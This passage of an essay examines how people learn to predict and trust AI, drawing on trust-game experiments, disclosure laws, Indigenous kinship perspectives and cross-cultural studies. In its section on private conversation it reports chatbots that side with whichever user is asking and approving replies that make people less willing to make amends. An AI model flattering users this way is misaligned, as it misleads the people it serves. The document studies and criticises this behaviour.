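In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She could ask each candidate a question, then either keep her points or give them to one candidate. If she gave them away, they tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate returned the number they had already decided on. Selectors also estimated how much each candidate would return. Everyone then saw both candidates' decisions, so the selector learned how much the candidate she had rejected would have returned.

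Some candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, which returned about 19 points on average, while human candidates returned about 11 or 12. When selectors didn't know which candidates were bots, they chose bots and humans about equally often. In the first experiment, they expected less than 14 points from the bots. Their estimates for humans started out accurate, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans who returned 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had attributed the bots' higher returns to the humans. The selectors made this mistake even though they could have recognized the bots by their messages, which were more than twice as long as the humans' messages.

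The second experiment, with 300 of the participants, tested whether labelling candidates as bots or humans would help. The labels made things worse at first. Selectors who could see them gave humans 59% of their investments in the first two rounds, but only 42% in the last five. By the end they expected about 18 points from bots, which was close to the truth, and 13 from humans, which was still too high. They also lost fewer points through poor choices than selectors without labels did.

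Selectors needed both the labels and the results to sort the candidates into two groups and learn what to expect from each, which is a simple form of discrimination. Without labels, selectors saw just as many results but did not connect the generous returns with the bots. Selectors who had labels but no experience relied on their prejudice against machines.

Labels help less when the two groups hardly differ. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players who reached a deal kept an average of 5.37 points when their partner was labelled as an AI and 5.26 when their partner was labelled as human. This difference may have been due to chance. The bots in Jiang's game were also unusually easy to learn about, because they all used the same model and the researchers had stopped them from adapting to other players.

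### Why private conversation teaches so little

The selectors received results that their own opinions could not influence, and they saw what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The woman who has quarrelled with her sister gets neither kind of feedback. If she skips the wedding, she will never know how attending would have gone. If her sister stops speaking to her, she can blame the advice, the old quarrel or her sister's character. The chatbot can tell her at once that she did the right thing, but it would only be agreeing with her again.

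Even on factual questions, she may check only the answers she doubts. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers, and she believes 90 and checks the other 10. If 5 of those 10 and 15 of the 90 are wrong, she has found a quarter of its mistakes. She will also learn nothing about the mistakes that matter most to her, the ones she finds convincing. Such incomplete feedback may be one reason why frequent users of AI were no less prone to self-projection than other people.

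To learn how reliable the chatbot is, a user would have to check some of the answers she believes as well as those she doubts, preferably chosen at random. She should also write down how confident she is in each answer before checking it, because it is easy to wrongly remember having had doubts all along.

For advice with no right answer, she can test whether the chatbot's verdict depends on who is asking. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree both with a user who asks if films are getting longer and with one who asks if they are getting shorter. She could start a new conversation in which the chatbot can't see the old ones, and describe the quarrel from her sister's side. If the chatbot then sides with the sister, she should give its approval little weight. If it gives the same verdict both times, that is some evidence that it wasn't just agreeing with her, though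 the verdict could still be wrong.

### What disclosure laws can do

Recent laws on companion chatbots mainly require companies to tell users that they are not talking to a person. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also by default remind them every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

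Such notices can correct a user who thinks they are talking to a person, but there is much less reason to expect them to improve anyone's predictions. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. People trusted the reply less and rated its quality lower when they thought an AI had written it. But an approving reply made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and these effects were just as large when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person.

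Labels worked better in Jiang's game because each candidate might have been a human or a bot, and selectors saw the results after every round. Most users of a companion app already know that it is an AI, but they don't know when it will be wrong or whether it would ever disagree with them, and they can't learn this from a reminder every three hours.

None of these experiments tested repeated reminders, so they provide no evidence that reminders help people predict a chatbot. Users might learn more from a notice that the chatbot often sides with them when most people would think they were in the wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest studying whether telling people about a chatbot's style would change which style they prefer. In the same study, researchers could ask users how often they expect the chatbot to disagree with them, then count how often it does.

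## Animist traditions and AI across cultures

The long trials of AI companions recruited people in Britain and the United States and used chatbots that talked much like human friends. Writers from several Indigenous nations, along with some anthropologists and designers, have proposed relationships with AI that don't depend on its resembling a human. Most of them focus on how people should treat a machine, or what encountering one feels like, and say little about predicting its behavior.

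### What people would owe a machine that is kin

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues ask how AI might join a "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, rocks and the wind. They wrote in reply to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, which they thought still put human flourishing first. They also wanted people to stop regarding AI as a tool or a slave. Three of the four each write from their own tradition, and all four say they don't speak for their communities.

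The historian Noelani Arista starts from the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into kalo (taro), the plant that has fed Hawaiians ever since. People still avoid arguing at meals when poi, made from kalo, is on the table. Arista wants people to treat AI with similar care, provided that both sides benefit. She writes that people currently imagine AI as adding to the power and wealth of its developers.

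The Lakota artist Suzanne Kite extends the obligations to the materials inside a computer. Her grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors that see, know and want to help. AI hardware contains mined minerals, so in her view anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines. She describes the *huŋká*, a Lakota ceremony for making human relatives, which calls for presents and a feast. An account she quotes advises anyone who wants to take part to consider first whether he can provide for it.

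These claims are about ethics, and neither Arista nor Kite suggests that treating an AI as kin would make it easier to predict. People can have strong obligations to relatives whose behaviour baffles them. Kite builds her part of the essay around *wakȟáŋ*, a word for the sacred that she explains as "that which cannot be understood".

Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, comes closer to making a prediction. He expects AIs to differ profoundly from one another, depending on their purpose, their code and their builders' values. He fears that powerful AIs working for governments and corporations will repeat their creators' mistakes, with worse consequences and less accountability. But he bases this forecast on who builds the systems and what those builders want, so someone who refused to call an AI kin could make the same forecast.

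In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, and he suggested accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. One later explained by email that companies had already advanced AI as an "exploitative, capitalist technology".

Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, answered the same question by working out how to address an AI. It would be *nisîmis* if it were a younger sibling and *nimis* if it were an older sister. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept an AI as kin himself, Goulet said yes, but pointed out that most people would treat a baby giraffe differently from a baby grandchild. He also thought many Cree would flatly refuse. Pechawis still believes the machines are kin.

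The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group (2020) addressed the question in a position paper, after two workshops in Hawaii with participants from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. The paper states that there is no single "Indigenous perspective", and that scholars have done harm by merging different peoples' practices into one. It also warns against outsiders "cherry-picking" the Indigenous ideas that suit them. Its guidelines let each community decide what place an AI should have among its relationships.

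The participants also wanted control over the hardware and software they use, so that they could trust them. This kind of trust depends on who runs a system, and a warm tone of voice would not increase it.

In one chapter, the media scholar Ashley Cordes, a member of the Coquille tribe, says that people owe an AI, among other things, a healthy "data diet" in return for its help. An AI that assesses loans may need financial records, for example, but it doesn't need details such as an applicant's race or weight, which can bias its decisions. A healthy data diet should make the AI's decisions better and fairer, but it wouldn't help a borrower tell which decisions were wrong.

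Kinship can also shape a program that nobody regards as a relative. In *Out of the Black Box*, Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) used an Aboriginal kinship system as the selection framework in genetic computing, in which a program generates many candidate solutions and combines the ones it selects.

### Techno-animism and its critics

Writers on Japan often use "techno-animism" to mean a readiness to find life or spirit in machines. They usually trace this readiness to Shinto, in which spirits called kami may inhabit both natural and man-made things.

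The best-known examples involve robots. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns 2026), an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, describes a memorial service in Japan for more than a hundred robot dogs. A priest chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits before freeing them from their mechanical bodies. In Kyoto, a robot preaches on emptiness and detachment, and claims to live without attachment more easily than a human can. Its authority comes partly from being unlike a human. Both examples are Buddhist, so the label "Shinto" is too simple for them.

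The memorial service expressed care, and Cearns says it also involved amusement, as bowing to a plastic doll did for the Siberian hunters. It doesn't show what the owners had expected their dogs to do while the dogs still worked. The dogs' makers had designed them to have a "sense of life", so the service also doesn't show that an old religion explains the owners' feelings.

In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Fabio Gygi objects to a utopian picture of Japan as a country where people and robots live in harmony, and to the "animist unconscious" that some anthropologists use to explain it. *Techno-animism in Japan* (2013) observes that debates about Japanese technology often refer briefly to Shinto as an underlying layer of belief, and uses Japanese cases to try out ideas in social theory. None of this work claims that Japanese users are better than others at predicting what a robot will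 do.

Cearns makes one claim that bears on prediction. She writes that people who talk to an AI as if it had intentions are drawing it into familiar social relations to find out what it can do. This resembles Bird-David's account of learning about a tree or an elephant by dealing with it. Whether this works must depend on how people deal with the AI. A user will learn more about a chatbot's abilities by giving it ten train journeys to plan and checking the results than by asking whether it likes trains, which will mostly show how it talks.

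*A(I)nimism*, a paper on an art installation, cites the writer Erik Hoel's suggestion that people faced with an AI they can't understand develop rituals to coax good results from it, as they might with a capricious spirit. Suppose an AI does a task well 70% of the time whether or not the user opens with a compliment. If she always opens with one, she will see about seven successes in ten and may wrongly credit the compliment. She can easily test whether it helps by leaving it out on some tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the results.

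### An installation that gives objects a voice

The installation described in *A(I)nimism* (2025) lets people converse with any object they choose. A visitor brings an object, such as a plush fox in a red scarf, to a "portal" inspired by the gates of Shinto shrines and says "awaken". A camera photographs the fox, and GPT-4 invents a personality to suit it. The system then speaks as the fox, while a light glows in a rhythm like breathing, until the visitor says "goodbye". The system stores the conversation and can recognise the fox next time.

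The designers hope to evoke empathy, wonder and reflection, but they report no study of whether visitors felt any of these. They worry about people becoming attached to the objects and about blurring the line between symbolic and literal belief.

Every stone that a visitor brings to the portal will answer, whereas Hallowell found that the Ojibwe regarded only some stones as alive. The fox has done nothing to suggest that it is a person. To predict its replies, a visitor would have to know about GPT-4 and the instructions the designers gave it, and knowing the fox well would not help.

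### The same chatbot in ten countries

If the popular account of techno-animism were right, people in Japan should take to a human-like chatbot more readily than people elsewhere. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports relevant data from ten countries.

In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday subjects such as food. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average of 3.98. Japan was in the group that found it less human-like, along with the United States, Germany and South Korea. That group's average was 3.29.

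When asked, three-quarters of all participants rated the chatbot as conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness or a soul. They wrote about how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied.

The second study had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two sets of cues:

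- **Design.** The human-like version had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a human emoji. It wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The plain version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- **Sociability.** The human-like version showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The plain version kept to facts and the task.

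Participants who used the chatbot with both sets of human-like cues rated it 0.39 points more human-like than participants who used the plainest version did, and they also wrote more to it. But they did not rate it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

Afterwards they played a trust game with the AI. Each participant had 100 points and could send some of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the AI decided how much to return. If she sent *x* points and got *y* back, she ended with

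(100 − *x*) + *y*

so sending points paid off only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the plainest, and the researchers could rule out all but a small average difference.

The amount sent measures reliance, not how well participants predicted the AI. The researchers had told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, so someone who sent nothing may have been reasoning well.

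The opposite effects in Brazil and Japan appeared in what people said about trust, not in how they played the game. Brazilians who used human-like versions reported more trust in the AI, were more eager to use it again and more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but no added warmth lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are used to human-like machines may expect more of them and notice when the machines seem inauthentic.

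A cultural explanation is possible, but the results are too uncertain to need one yet. Each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. They made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. If the cues had no effect, about five of those estimates would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Japanese participants did not rate the chatbot as significantly more human-like even in the version with both sets of cues, so it is hard to say that seeing it as human lowered anyone's trust.

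### Exploiting an AI in Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) tested how people treat an AI that cooperates with them. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two games and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played once, against either a human or an AI.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma and the other was a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100, which left the first player with nothing. The table shows how often people cooperated.

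| Game and country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

Americans were far more willing to exploit a cooperative AI than a cooperative human. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, while participants in Japan who had done the same averaged 2.5.

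Karpus and colleagues' data do not establish their claim that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan. Second players in Japan also cooperated 10 percentage points less with the AI than with humans, and the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference that size. There is stronger evidence that people in Japan exploit AI less than Americans do, though it comes mainly from the trust game.

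These differences in treatment did not come from different predictions. Across both games, 57% of people in Japan and 63% of Americans expected the AI to cooperate, a gap that could be due to chance.

The Japanese predictions were not especially accurate either. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers made the AI cooperate as often as human players in Japan had (41% of the time), and 45% of participants predicted that it would cooperate. Guesses like these would be right about 51% of the time, whereas always predicting that the AI would refuse would be right 59% of the time. Participants had no way to tell when the AI would cooperate, because each choice was random.

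Karpus and colleagues suggest that the guilt in Japan may come from beliefs about robots' emotions, greater concern about reputation, or imagining a human who benefits from the AI's winnings. An older experiment also makes a simple contrast between the two countries less convincing. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) found that people cooperated less with machines than with humans, and that the ethnicity of a machine's virtual face could reduce this bias in both Japan and the United States. That looks more like loyalty to one's own group than a belief about spirits.

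### What a test of animism would have to measure

None of these experiments measured animism. Karpus and colleagues say they use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives.

A person's country is a poor predictor even of how they see a chatbot. The average ratings of the two groups of countries in the first chatbot study differed by 0.69 points, but ratings within each group varied much more than that. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group only about 66% of the time. The guests at Pechawis's dinner disagreed with their host, and a survey that recorded them all as Canadian or Native would not have shown this disagreement.

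The machines also differ. A robot dog has a body and may stay in someone's home for years. The chatbot discussed food for four minutes, and the AI in the games made a single choice without any conversation. A person might be attached enough to a robot dog to hold a funeral for it, but feel nothing for the chatbot or the AI in the games.

Researchers could measure this better by asking about particular things. Suppose a questionnaire lists ten devices and asks people to rate from 0 to 5 how far they regard each one as a person. Someone who gives every device a 1 gets a total of 10, and so does someone who gives two devices a 5 and the rest a 0. The second person is more like the old man who told Hallowell that some stones were alive, but the totals don't show this difference. Researchers would also have to ask what those two devices had done that led the person to rate them so highly, and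 what would change the person's mind.

A measure of animism should include questions about spirits, but they are not enough. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot on several traits, including having a soul, but a high rating would not show whether a person felt any obligation to the chatbot or was wary of it. Hallowell's wary Ojibwe friends would have scored low on a questionnaire that counted trust in a machine as a sign of animism.

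Researchers could then recruit people from one country who had similar experience of AI but differed on these questions, show them all the same record of an AI's work, and ask how likely it was to succeed at each of its next tasks. Someone used to judging each thing by its conduct might be better at telling which tasks the AI would succeed at and which it would fail. Someone who is cautious about every person might simply give lower estimates, which would improve calibration if the AI was less reliable than it seemed and lead to undertrust if it wasn't.

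Researchers could not write the survey questions on their own. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group holds that Indigenous communities must control how anyone collects and analyses data about them. The questions would also have to change for each community. Plains Cree grammar, for instance, classes a record player as animate and a television as inanimate, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Asking Cree speakers whether "machines" are alive would tell researchers as little as asking whether stones in general are alive.
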